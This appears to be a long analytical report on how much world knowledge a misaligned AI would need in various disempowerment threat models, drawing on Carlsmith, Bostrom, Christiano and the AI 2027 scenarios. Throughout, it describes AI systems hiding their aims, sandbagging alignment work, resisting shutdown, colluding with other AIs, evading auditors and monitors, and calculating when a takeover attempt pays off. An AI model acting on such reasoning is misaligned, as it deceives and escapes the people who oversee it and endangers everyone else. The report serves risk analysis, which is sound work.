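# How much of the world a misaligned AI must understand: sudden takeover, gradual influence and ordinary commerce compared

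## What strategic awareness is, and how narrow or broad it can be

Arguments that artificial intelligence could end human control over the future depend on scenarios for how that would happen. In one, an AI system outmanoeuvres governments and armed forces. In another, it builds influence inside a company or grows rich by trading. In others, no AI plans to take control, and people hand it over gradually. Which of these scenarios require a system that understands the whole world, and which require one that understands only the part it operates in? A catastrophe that requires little understanding could in principle come from less advanced systems, but it is not necessarily more likely.

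Researchers call such a story a threat model, a step-by-step causal account of how AI could cause a specified harm. The harm here is disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. Most of these stories feature misaligned AI, which pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is bad at its job but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the firm than one giving a poor presentation.

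### Power as a means to other ends

The usual reason for expecting a misaligned AI to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Later lists of these shared means include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and better technology.

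Carlsmith illustrates the difference between power-seeking and other failures with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. Town B may suffer badly, but the failure does not grow. The system would be power-seeking if it hacked into more computers to calculate how to supply town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid, because it would then be gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend.

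Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence depends on strategic awareness because it covers only systems that already plan with a good model of what power does. Extra computers might help the grid controller, but if it models only power lines, demand and weather, it cannot take that benefit into account when it plans.

Even a system that has the knowledge might not behave as the claim predicts. People are an obvious counterexample, since most of them do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that most people will not try to found a billion-dollar company, because the returns on the effort are too low, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether someone pursues power therefore depends largely on their circumstances and abilities. A harder objection is that training might leave a system with the habit of never considering plans to grab power,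 even though it could see their advantages. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would be easy to arrange.

Formal results do not settle the matter either. Mathematicians have shown that optimal behaviour in some decision models tends to keep options open or to gain power, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that these results do not guarantee that a trained system will behave optimally in that sense. In a later essay, part of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith concedes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI needs more than some incentive to seek power before it will try. Its chance of success, its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, the consequences of failing and the appeal of just doing its job must all favour the attempt.

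### Carlsmith's definition

The argument in the 2021 report concerns systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping "different forms of power" over people and the real-world environment.

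As a rough test, Carlsmith asks what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. A strategically aware system could answer both questions about as well as a person could, and it would use the models behind those answers when making plans.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lacks strategic awareness. It counts as an agentic planner on Carlsmith's definition, since it searches for moves that lead to a win, but its model covers only the Go board. A language model of the GPT-3 generation might have absorbed plenty of information about companies, computers and governments, but it also lacked strategic awareness if it didn't use that information to choose actions towards an objective. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not count as strategic awareness, because a program can write the plan without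 choosing its actions to bring about what the plan describes.

The definition applies to whole systems, which may consist of many parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with one program to propose plans, another to forecast their effect on earnings, and a third to predict whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical. The combined system plans strategically for the company, even though none of the individual programs needs to.

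Carlsmith says strategic awareness "comes in degrees" but doesn't specify them, so his test may require less knowledge than his definition. A system that knows only its own data centre could answer both questions sensibly: more machines would finish its jobs sooner, and if it blocked the shutdown command, an engineer would cut the power. Neither answer involves states or armies. But "different forms of power" over people also include political, economic and military power, and a full human answer to the shutdown question might mention the police, the courts and whoever controls the electricity supply. Two people can therefore agree that a threat model "requires strategic awareness" while imagining very different systems.

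### Two neighbouring ideas

Carlsmith points to a closely related concept from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines "big-picture strategic awareness" as having a world model that includes strategically important general facts. Its examples are simple facts, such as that the system runs on computing hardware, that it stops running if someone switches the hardware off, and that there is an Internet that connects to more hardware. A system that knew such facts and had a general ability to reason backwards from goals to actions would have grounds to resist shutdown.

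Arbital also separates a rough grasp of the big picture from the detailed knowledge needed to act on it. A system might represent the fact that its programmers can change its goals, and that it achieves nothing once it stops running, well before it could model mobile phones or Internet security. In the entry's example, a system trying to escape by disguising its memory operations as a phone signal would have to connect facts about its hardware, phones, the network and the people or programs that might catch it. A reason to seek power can therefore require much less knowledge than a workable way to get it.

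Most researchers who test language models use the term "situational awareness", which means something different from strategic awareness. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. "Awareness" here does not imply consciousness. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), situational awareness means having and using certain knowledge, an ability that researchers can test through behaviour and that ranges from basic to advanced.

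Definitions of strategic awareness vary in how much of the outside world they cover. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) divides current tests into three groups, which check whether a model can tell what stage of its lifecycle it is in, whether it detects outside factors such as threats, and whether it adapts its behaviour accordingly. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates general information about the world, including how machine learning works, from "self-locating" information about which system the model is, who is training it and on what reward. Under this division, a model can have a lot of one and little of the other.

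So a system can have situational awareness without strategic awareness, or the reverse. A chatbot might recognise a safety test from its wording but have no representation of what it could do with money or servers. A forecasting system might model armies, elections and chip factories in detail without connecting any of it to its own position. A system also doesn't always need much information about its own identity and situation to plan for power. Carlsmith notes that a model could conclude that good behaviour in training will probably bring it more power later, whoever it is and whatever the date.

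The terminology is unsettled, which causes confusion. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, propose five levels of situational awareness. The fourth, which they call "strategic awareness", is reasoning about how the system's outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's concept, since a system could reach the fourth level knowing only its developers' habits. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) lists classifying the types of situational awareness among the tasks still to do.

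### A scale of four steps

The scale below, devised for this report, sorts an AI's knowledge by how much of the world it covers. The right-hand column shows what the same goal, "obtain more computing power", looks like at each step.

| Step | What the AI's planning model covers | "Obtain more computing power" |
|---|---|---|
| Task and score | The task, its rules and the measure of success | Spend more of the allotted processor time, because longer searches score higher |
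| Immediate setting | Tools, files, overseers, the off switch | Start jobs on idle machines in the shared cluster before the engineer reads the morning's usage log |
| One organisation or market | Managers, budgets, customers, competitors, prices | Persuade the finance department to buy servers, or earn the money to rent them |
| The world | States, armed forces, infrastructure, rival AIs, humanity's chances of recovery | Secure chip supplies and data centres against governments and rival AIs that might take them back |

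Strategic awareness is *local* if it covers only a task, a setting, or a single organisation or market, and *global* if it covers the world. Counting the task step as strategic awareness is generous, since AlphaGo sits there and has none in Carlsmith's sense. The scale includes that step because something like resource-gathering already occurs there. When OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room, the agents learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps, although the reward depended only on who saw whom. How far they planned this is unclear, and reinforcement can produce such behaviour without any understanding.

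The scale measures the breadth of an AI's knowledge, not its skill. An AI that is superb at breaking into computers and copying itself could do enormous damage with almost no understanding of politics. An AI can also have the knowledge at a broader step without the knowledge at a narrower one. The forecasting system that models armies and elections has knowledge at the world step but may know nothing about its own off switch. For a given threat model, the relevant knowledge is whatever the AI's planning has to draw on, wherever that falls on the scale.

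### Finding what a threat model requires

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery each need their own explanation, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The knowledge an AI needs can also be assessed step by step. For each threat model, this report lists the steps up to the final harm, marks those the AI must choose by foresight, and identifies what the AI must know to choose each of them. The broadest knowledge that any of these steps requires is the threat model's *awareness requirement*. Steps supplied by training, selection, chance or people do not add to it.

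Suppose a company sets an AI agent to speed up its computing jobs, and training has left the agent with the aim of finishing as many jobs as possible, regardless of their value. The agent works out that idle machines elsewhere in the cluster would raise its count, and takes them. An engineer notices, likes the results and makes the arrangement permanent. Other firms copy it, and some years later an entire industry depends on systems that nobody can safely remove. The agent planned only the first step, and people's decisions led to the rest. It therefore needed to understand only the cluster, even though the consequences reached far beyond it.

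Small changes to the story change how much the agent must know. If it holds back until the company relies on it, because it foresees that managers would otherwise remove it, it needs knowledge of an organisation. If it encourages other firms to adopt the system so that a ban would be too damaging for any government to impose, it needs knowledge of the world. We can test whether a step requires such knowledge by asking whether it could still happen without it. Dependence can build up across an industry without any AI foreseeing it, but an AI cannot plan to forestall a government ban without some representation of governments.

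Deciding whether to act may require broader knowledge than acting does. Carlsmith describes an employee who considers stealing $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She needs to understand the payment system to commit the theft, but to judge whether it is worth trying, she also has to think about the police, a new identity and life in another country. An AI that weighs its chances as carefully would also need broader knowledge, but one that overlooks the risks or cares little about failure could act without it. Such an AI might act sooner and fail more often.

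A plan also needs more than knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki have a separate dimension for strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a plan goes wrong. They point out that some serious failures involve no strategic competence. An AI may know that a government could shut it down but not know how to prevent this. Or it may know how to gain power but, as Carlsmith stresses, never include that option among the plans it compares. An AI that meets an awareness requirement can choose a step, but it may not choose it or succeed at it.

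Any such requirement is provisional, because people are poor judges of what a task demands. Carlsmith's impression is that claims of the form "humans use this ability for this task, so an AI will need it too" have a bad track record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with little broad understanding of what is going on, though someone might have expected driving to require it. An awareness requirement holds for a threat model as its proponents describe it, but no longer holds if someone finds a way for the same step to happen with less knowledge.

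## Sudden takeover and the knowledge each step of it needs

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, one system or a closely coordinated group hides its aims until it is far more capable than anyone who might oppose it, then takes control irreversibly. This is the threat model that most obviously requires an AI to understand the whole world, though the AI doesn't need all of that understanding at the start. The system that begins a takeover also may not be the one that finishes it.

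### From Bostrom to *AI 2027*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources that is, in the definition Carlsmith quotes, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People build an AI that is good at designing AI, and it improves itself until it far surpasses them. While it is weak, it cooperates, because people would shut it down or alter it if it misbehaved. Once it is far more capable, it prepares in secret, and it acts openly when it no longer needs secrecy. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack a "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of good aims, because an AI with bad aims would behave just as well while people could still stop it.

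Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retold the story for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, is not yet superintelligent when it starts working against its developer. It gets copies of itself out of the company and gathers money and human helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the route, and they do not offer the story as a forecast. They compare this to chess, where an amateur can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves will beat them.

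The fullest recent version is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, running as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks much more than honesty, and its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Safety researchers find signs of this, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials, then makes a deal with the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned. Together they design a successor, Consensus-1, which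 replaces them both and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In that story, people lose their last plausible chance of keeping control around the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing starts. AI capabilities grow suddenly, but the attack comes late, when hardly anyone can resist it.

The AI Futures Project has since changed both the plot and the dates. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant in which OpenBrain has strong American rivals and Agent-4 fights back when the government shuts it down. The year 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of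 the scenario's pace. The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, presents a recommended course in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless someone deliberately slowed development. These revisions affect estimates of when an AI might be capable of a takeover, but don't settle what it would have to know.

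### What the AI must know at each stage

These stories share five stages. The AI conceals its aims, grows more capable, chooses a moment to act, overcomes resistance and keeps control afterwards.

To hide its aims, an AI mostly needs local knowledge: who checks its work, what they can see and what would alarm them. Agent-4 recognises tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. It deliberately does badly only on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. The clues that do expose it are also local. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been working to spoil them. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

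Some concealment requires no planning. *AI 2027* describes an earlier model, Agent-3, that is already misaligned but has never worked out its long-term goals. It flatters its users and covers up failures, but otherwise does its work. It has no plot yet, so researchers who looked for one would find nothing.

People do much of the work in the next stage, since AI companies want more capable systems and pay for them. The AI contributes its knowledge of machine learning, which is the subject of its own work. Making sure that the next system shares its aims is harder. Agent-4 starts with the same poor tools for this as human researchers. It also has a jumble of conflicting drives, and has to decide which are its real goals before it can pass them on. That is a difficult technical problem, but an AI could solve it without knowing anything about armies.

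Choosing the moment is different because the AI has to compare its chances now with its chances later. In November and December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup. It decides against one because people could probably still "pull the plug", and keeps building influence through ordinary politics. Waiting is also risky, since a rival may catch up or the developer may replace the AI with something better. To decide, an AI needs some idea of what governments could do to it, how fast rival AIs are improving and whether its position is getting stronger. It also needs a reason to be patient. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers would help it, but it might not have time to hack into them.

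The 2026 variant shows an AI using this knowledge and backing down. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in several countries, yet they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. Most of that chance depends on turning human governments against each other. They can't wait, because the United States has more computing power and its own AI will soon overtake them, so they try to escalate the crisis. Iran attacks an American company's data centre, and the United States retaliates but does not escalate. The two AIs conclude that the war they need is unlikely to come, and they negotiate instead. To reach that conclusion, they had to understand how states respond to attacks.

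Without such knowledge, an AI might choose its moment by a local signal, such as its monitors going offline. That could be a good time to escape from a data centre, but the AI could infer little from it about whether it would survive the following month. It might also strike at the right moment by luck, but a takeover that depends on luck is much less likely.

To overcome resistance, the AI must know who could resist and how, including armed forces, police, network operators, other AI companies and their AIs. This knowledge has to be broad, though the AI's political skill may be fairly ordinary. AI 2027 avoids giving Agent-5 magical powers of persuasion, and says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But a lobbyist knows which officials matter, what they fear and what they will trade. Agent-5 learns this from the officials themselves,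 who consult it for hours a day. It then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing.

The last step is keeping control, since an AI that seizes control for a week and then loses it has not disempowered humanity. The AI runs on chips, electricity and cooling, which people supply at first. It has to know what it depends on, who could cut it off, and whether survivors or a rival AI could recover. Without this knowledge, it might defeat every army and then stop working because it runs out of spare parts. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it attacks, because more time lets it consolidate its power. By the time it attacks, its robot economy covers large areas of land and sea, and the deal between the two AIs that created it has left it without a rival.

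The first two stages therefore require knowledge of a task, its overseers and perhaps one company. The AI needs knowledge of the world for the last three, because it has to succeed against everyone who could stop it, including people it has never dealt with.

### When an attempt looks worthwhile

An AI that could take over might still prefer not to try. Carlsmith reduces the decision to a comparison between the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best power-seeking plan, and its best option that doesn't seek power. The AI has some estimate of how likely the rogue plan is to succeed. Success consists of a payoff, which is the power the AI ends up with and the circumstances in which it would use it, and a path, which is what the AI has to do to get there.

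The AI then values each part according to its motives. Carlsmith calls its desire for the payoff "ambition", its dislike of the path "inhibition", its dislike of failed attempts "failure aversion" and its liking for the best non-rogue option "satisfaction".

Some invented numbers show how knowledge enters the decision. Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued compliance at 20. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average. An attempt therefore pays only if *p* is above 20%. In general, the chance of success must exceed

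(compliance − failure) ÷ (success − failure).

Now suppose the AI has a 50% chance of escaping its operators and seizing the machines it wants, but a state would then defeat it nine times out of ten. Its true chance of success is 50% × 10%, or 5%. The attempt is worth 5, so an AI that knew this would comply. An AI whose model of the world leaves out states would think it had a 50% chance and that the attempt was worth 50, so it would try, and would fail 19 times out of 20.

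An AI with a narrow model of the world might therefore still attempt a takeover. Its ignorance can even lead it to make an attempt that a better-informed AI would have avoided, though the attempt will probably fail. The AI might still do a lot of damage before it fails, since large accidents may require little awareness.

Overlooking something leads the AI to the wrong decision only if it changes whether an attempt is worthwhile. If the AI had a 40% chance of surviving the state's response, its true chance of success would be 20% and the attempt would break even. Ignorance can also hold an AI back. An AI that doesn't know some foreign governments would be willing to shelter it might put its chances at 10% when they are really 30%, and so not make a worthwhile attempt.

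The threshold depends as much on the AI's motives as on its chances of success. In the table below, each case after the first changes one value, and the AI always believes it has a 50% chance of success.

| Case | Success | Failure | Compliance | Chance needed | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% | Yes |
| It dislikes what it must do to succeed | 70 | 0 | 20 | about 29% | Yes |
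| It must share the payoff equally with another AI | 50 | 0 | 20 | 40% | Yes |
| It fears failure | 100 | −80 | 20 | about 56% | No |
| It is happier with its present work | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% | No |

Carlsmith assumes only that a real AI would give more weight to likelier outcomes, not that it would calculate so neatly. He concludes from the framework that developers can influence both an AI's options and its motives, and that neither has to be perfect if the combination makes compliance the better choice. He compares this to how societies reduce crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He is wary of making failure worse for the AI, for both ethical and practical reasons.

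But a deterrent works only if the AI knows about it. An army can't deter an AI that doesn't know armies exist, though it may still defeat that AI. Better conditions for compliance, or an obvious lock on the server, can influence an AI that knows only its immediate setting. For AIs with such limited knowledge, measures close to the AI should therefore prevent more attempts than threats of a later government response.

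Repeated attempts could make a successful takeover more likely, even if each attempt would probably fail. If 20 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. Real attempts would hardly be independent, because people would learn from the first failures what to guard against, provided they noticed them and understood what had happened. An AI with a better model of the world might also learn from the failures of others.

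### Vulnerability and knowledge

Carlsmith uses "global vulnerability" for a condition in which humanity keeps its power only because AIs do not choose to seek it, or because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do. In a local vulnerability, the result would be bad but recoverable if either of these failed. For example, an AI might be able to manipulate its training to preserve its values, but not to escape or take over.

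"Local" and "global" here describe how much damage an AI could do, not how much it knows. People may have connected a system to so much infrastructure that it could take over, even though it doesn't know that it could. Carlsmith lists an AI's model of the world, capabilities and environment among the things that determine its options. Not knowing about a route to takeover can therefore keep an AI from using it, but only until the AI learns about it. In *AI 2027*, officials teach Agent-5 about government just by asking for its advice.

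### If the AI is overwhelmingly stronger

Comparing options is much simpler for an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways, a condition Carlsmith notes is slightly stronger than Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure because it is very unlikely to fail. If it dislikes one route, it can probably find another. It only has to see some benefit in controlling the world, compared with its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic argument for AI takeover relies on this extreme case.

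The AI then also needs less knowledge to decide whether to make the attempt. In the first numerical example, an AI with a true 99% chance of success could estimate it at only 30% and still go ahead. It doesn't need to predict how a particular government will respond if no response could stop it.

An AI needs less detailed knowledge to carry out the takeover, but that knowledge must be just as broad. An AI with far better weapons might defeat an army without understanding how the army makes decisions, but it would still have to find the army, recognise it as an obstacle and act against it. The same is true of power stations, rival data centres and anyone trying to rebuild.

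An AI strong enough to survive surprises might not need to know any of this beforehand. Imagine an immensely capable system whose only goal is to keep its own computers running. It removes whatever gets in the way, first a technician, then the police, then an army, without planning to conquer the world or anticipating any of these opponents. Such a system could begin with a purely local model of the world. But by the time it is planning against armies, it has a model of armies, and it needs one of industry before it can do without human suppliers. It still needs global knowledge, but later, and its strength gives it time to learn.

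That time may be short. Agent-5 has no special training outside AI research, but it can quickly teach itself from readily available material to outdo human experts. A system like that would still need global awareness to take over, but the lack of it would protect people only briefly.

It is uncertain whether any AI will be this far ahead. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" if capabilities rise very fast, and his best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could break through today's defences. But by the time the first superintelligence arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already be strengthening security and watching for misbehaviour, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own. With a smaller lead, the details would matter again, and the AI would also have to understand these other systems.

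### Taking over one company first

*AI 2027* suggests another way to reduce what an AI must know. Agent-4 captures one company's research programme and builds a successor, Agent-5, to conquer the world. Its instructions to Agent-5 amount to making the world safe for Agent-4, with the details left for later. Could an AI start a takeover while understanding only its own company?

The scenario as written does not quite show this. Agent-4 already thinks about how much it could achieve with the whole world's industry and science, and it wants Agent-5 to accumulate power and eliminate threats. But a version with a narrower AI is easy to construct. Suppose an AI that does AI research has never thought about taking over anything and only wants future models to share its values. It knows how its company trains and tests models, and what evidence would make managers halt the work. It secretly gives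 the next system its own aims. That system is much more capable, learns about governments and armies, and sees how power would serve those aims.

For this to work, the first AI must pass its aims on to a more capable system, which people cannot yet do reliably with their own aims. Those aims must also be ones that the more capable system could serve better with more power. And people must keep trusting the AI while it works. In *AI 2027* they do so largely because of the race with China, which Agent-4 did not have to start.

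In the 2026 variant, that trust runs out. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its aims, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with the Chinese company's AI. After the United States and China both shut it down, it appeals to dozens of other governments, playing on their fear of American dominance. Knowing about OpenBrain would not have helped with most of this. An AI that understands only its company can rely on its successor as long as the company keeps it running, but has no other source of help after that.

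The boundary of "one company" also becomes less clear as the company grows. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, government officials on its oversight committee and a contract with the Department of Defense. An AI would have to learn a good deal about the American state to manage relations with the officials and the department.

A takeover that starts inside one company therefore still requires knowledge of the wider world, but a later system is the one that has it. This matters for safety because the first system, the one people still have a reasonable chance of stopping, may understand only its local situation. If OpenBrain tested that system for an understanding of world politics and found none, it would have learned very little about what the system's successor might do.

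### Sharing the knowledge among many AIs

Suppose instead that no single AI understands enough. One knows computer security, another knows a defence ministry and a third manages a port. They might combine what they know into a plan that none could have made alone.

If they do, the group has global awareness even though its members lack it. Carlsmith's definition allows for systems of many parts. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, because it happens all the time in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. A researcher who questioned one copy might therefore find neither the group's motive nor its knowledge. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory bank, which would make it easy to pool what they know.

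Separate AIs would find it harder. Carlsmith points out that people can monitor communication even between copies of one model, and that each copy might want power for itself. AIs with different aims need a bargain that each expects to benefit from, and sharing usually makes each one's payoff smaller. In the table above, dividing the payoff equally raises the chance of success that an AI needs from 20% to 40%. The AIs might coordinate without messages if each could predict what the others would do, but they would need to know more about one another.

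Better information can also persuade them not to attack. In the earlier example, one AI might know that it has a 50% chance of escaping, while another knows that a state would then win nine times out of ten. Together they would calculate a 5% chance of success and keep complying. Agent-4 and Deep-2 do something similar in the 2026 variant. If control of everything is worth 100, a 10% chance of it is worth 10, which they would still have to divide. Instead, they threaten an attack and get a deal that gives Deep-2 half of space and Agent-4 a quarter. If they value space in proportion to their share of it, both do far better from the deal. They still rely on knowing what the American side fears and would accept.

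Carlsmith also describes AIs that go rogue without coordinating. One company's best model turns against its operators, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and the second model turns against them for its own reasons. If enough systems did this at about the same time, people could lose control without any AI, or any group of AIs, having understood the whole situation. But this scenario needs an explanation of why so many systems are misaligned and why they turn against people so close together, since longer gaps would give people time to deal with each one. No AI would have a plan for keeping control either, so the loss would last only if conditions afterward happened to prevent people from recovering.

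## AI systems that seek influence gradually inside institutions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, offered an explanation of how many AI systems could turn against people at about the same time without a shared plan, and why people could not recover afterwards. In his scenario, AI systems make themselves useful in so many institutions that society comes to depend on them, and then they fail together. Zack Davis, in a comment on the piece, described this as Bostrom's treacherous turn happening piecemeal, in different systems across society.

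The systems can gain most of their influence with local knowledge. Whether they also need global knowledge depends on how the final failure happens.

### Gaining influence by being useful

The second part of Christiano's essay explains how training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out an enormous number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies might pursue the intended goal. Others might seek influence, and they would score well too, because performing well would get them more responsibility. Developers can't tell from the score which kind they have.

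Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking policies would be. Many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is very specific. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. That protection may not last, because a capable system that still understands the goal imperfectly might raise its score as much by seeking slightly more influence as by understanding the goal slightly better.

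Christiano assumes that these systems understand the world in detail, but at this stage they need little of that understanding. A system that assesses benefit claims can win a larger role by knowing which decisions the auditors reopen and what its managers like to see in a monthly report, without knowing anything about armies or rival AIs. The same is true of Christiano's own examples, such as an AI that gives reasonable-looking policy advice so that officials will consult it more widely.

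People will try to suppress influence-seeking, and Christiano calls these attempts "immune systems". He argues that they work only while whoever runs them understands more than the AIs do. If a company gives more responsibility to AIs that seem nice and straightforward, for example, then seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. If the AIs can outthink human auditors, the company has to automate the auditing, and the auditing system may seek influence as well.

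Tobias Baumann objected in the same discussion that people and companies also seek influence, and that societies usually keep this in check to some degree. The disagreement is mostly about whether these checks can keep up with AI systems. A corrupt official faces auditors of roughly her own ability, but an AI might face auditors who cannot follow its work. To evade them, it needs great skill and a very detailed understanding of the audit, but it needs to know little beyond the organisation that carries it out.

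Some systems would fail badly along the way. Christiano imagines an automated company that runs off with its money, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. Such failures would warn people, though perhaps not strongly enough. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before the final, very large one.

### Defecting once people can no longer recover

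The last stage begins when people could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", a breakdown of many automated systems at once. Until then, an influence-seeking AI does best by behaving well, because people would fix the failure and carry on. From then on, Christiano argues, it has more to gain from having influence after the catastrophe than from staying on good terms with existing institutions.

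But to defect for this reason, an AI must judge how many other systems would fail along with it, whether people could restore food and electricity supplies without them, and who would hold power afterwards. It can't see any of this from inside one organisation. If each system decides whether to defect by predicting what would follow, gradual influence-seeking requires global awareness, just as sudden takeover does.

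Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted this stage for a different reason. In the comments on the essay, he pointed out that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to police each other. Similarly, the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that doesn't make such coups likely.

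Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Leaders of rich democracies don't do this today because they would gain nothing by it, but Dai suggested that an AI might. It might expect people to take back its influence unless it acts first. It might also expect to seize their property in the confusion, or to be given more power by frightened people to deal with the crisis.

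Dai's answer makes defection more plausible, but it also requires the AI to know more, since each of these expectations is a forecast of how whole societies will behave. An AI that understands only its own organisation can't make such forecasts. But it also can't see what it would lose in a general collapse, so it would not hold back for the reason Ngo gives.

### Failing together without judging the state of the world

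The systems might still fail together even if none of them had worked out that people could not recover. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) described a world in which AIs run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. People understand few of the details, so they judge the systems by results, and AIs do most of the monitoring of other AIs. A single AI that misbehaved would fail, because the others would stop or report it.

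In that world, an AI has good reason to revolt only if the other AIs will too. Christiano compares this to a coup, which has two equilibria. In one, every AI behaves because it expects the rest to crush it if it doesn't. In the other, all the AIs revolt, so none has to fear the rest.

A war could tip the world from one equilibrium to the other by making it harder for people to notice problems and intervene. Or a few systems might start behaving strangely, and others might join in, taking this as a sign that people are losing control. AIs might also deliberately signal to each other that it is time to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors it takes to start one.

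An AI could contribute to a widespread failure while knowing only what the systems around it are doing. Suppose ten AIs run a country's infrastructure and a shock makes the first stop cooperating. The second stops when it sees that one other system has stopped, the third when it sees two, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten will fail, although each has only counted how many others have stopped. But if the fourth system waits for four others instead of three, only the first three fail and the other seven keep working. A small difference in one system can therefore determine whether the shock causes a limited incident or a catastrophe, and none of the ten needs to know which will happen.

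Many AI systems would be ready to defect only if they shared a flaw. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are very likely to share their flaws, and that similar training methods could spread a flaw across companies and generations of models. When one company's AI needs help from another's, the second AI is more likely to refuse if it was trained quite differently.

The local signal must also come at the right time, and Christiano suggests how training might teach AIs not to act too early. If an AI wrecks a server, developers will train it not to. It may learn to behave, or it may learn that misbehaviour succeeds only when it is too large for anyone to correct afterwards. It would then regard small attempts as mistakes, even if it had never assessed the state of the world.

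But training of this sort can teach an AI only which attempts fail, because no AI has ever carried out an irreversible defection that training could reward. An AI that had learned to wait for a big enough opportunity would know only that the current one was bigger than those its developers had punished it for taking. Unless it could also reason about the wider world, it would probably act too soon. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and gave the outcomes he described a probability in the tens of percent, but did not call them very likely.

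A cascade of failures requires even less of the AIs, because they need no goals and each has to understand only its own task. *What failure looks like* describes a cascade that begins when a conflict, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Their malfunctions make conditions stranger for the other systems, and frightened people make mistakes too.

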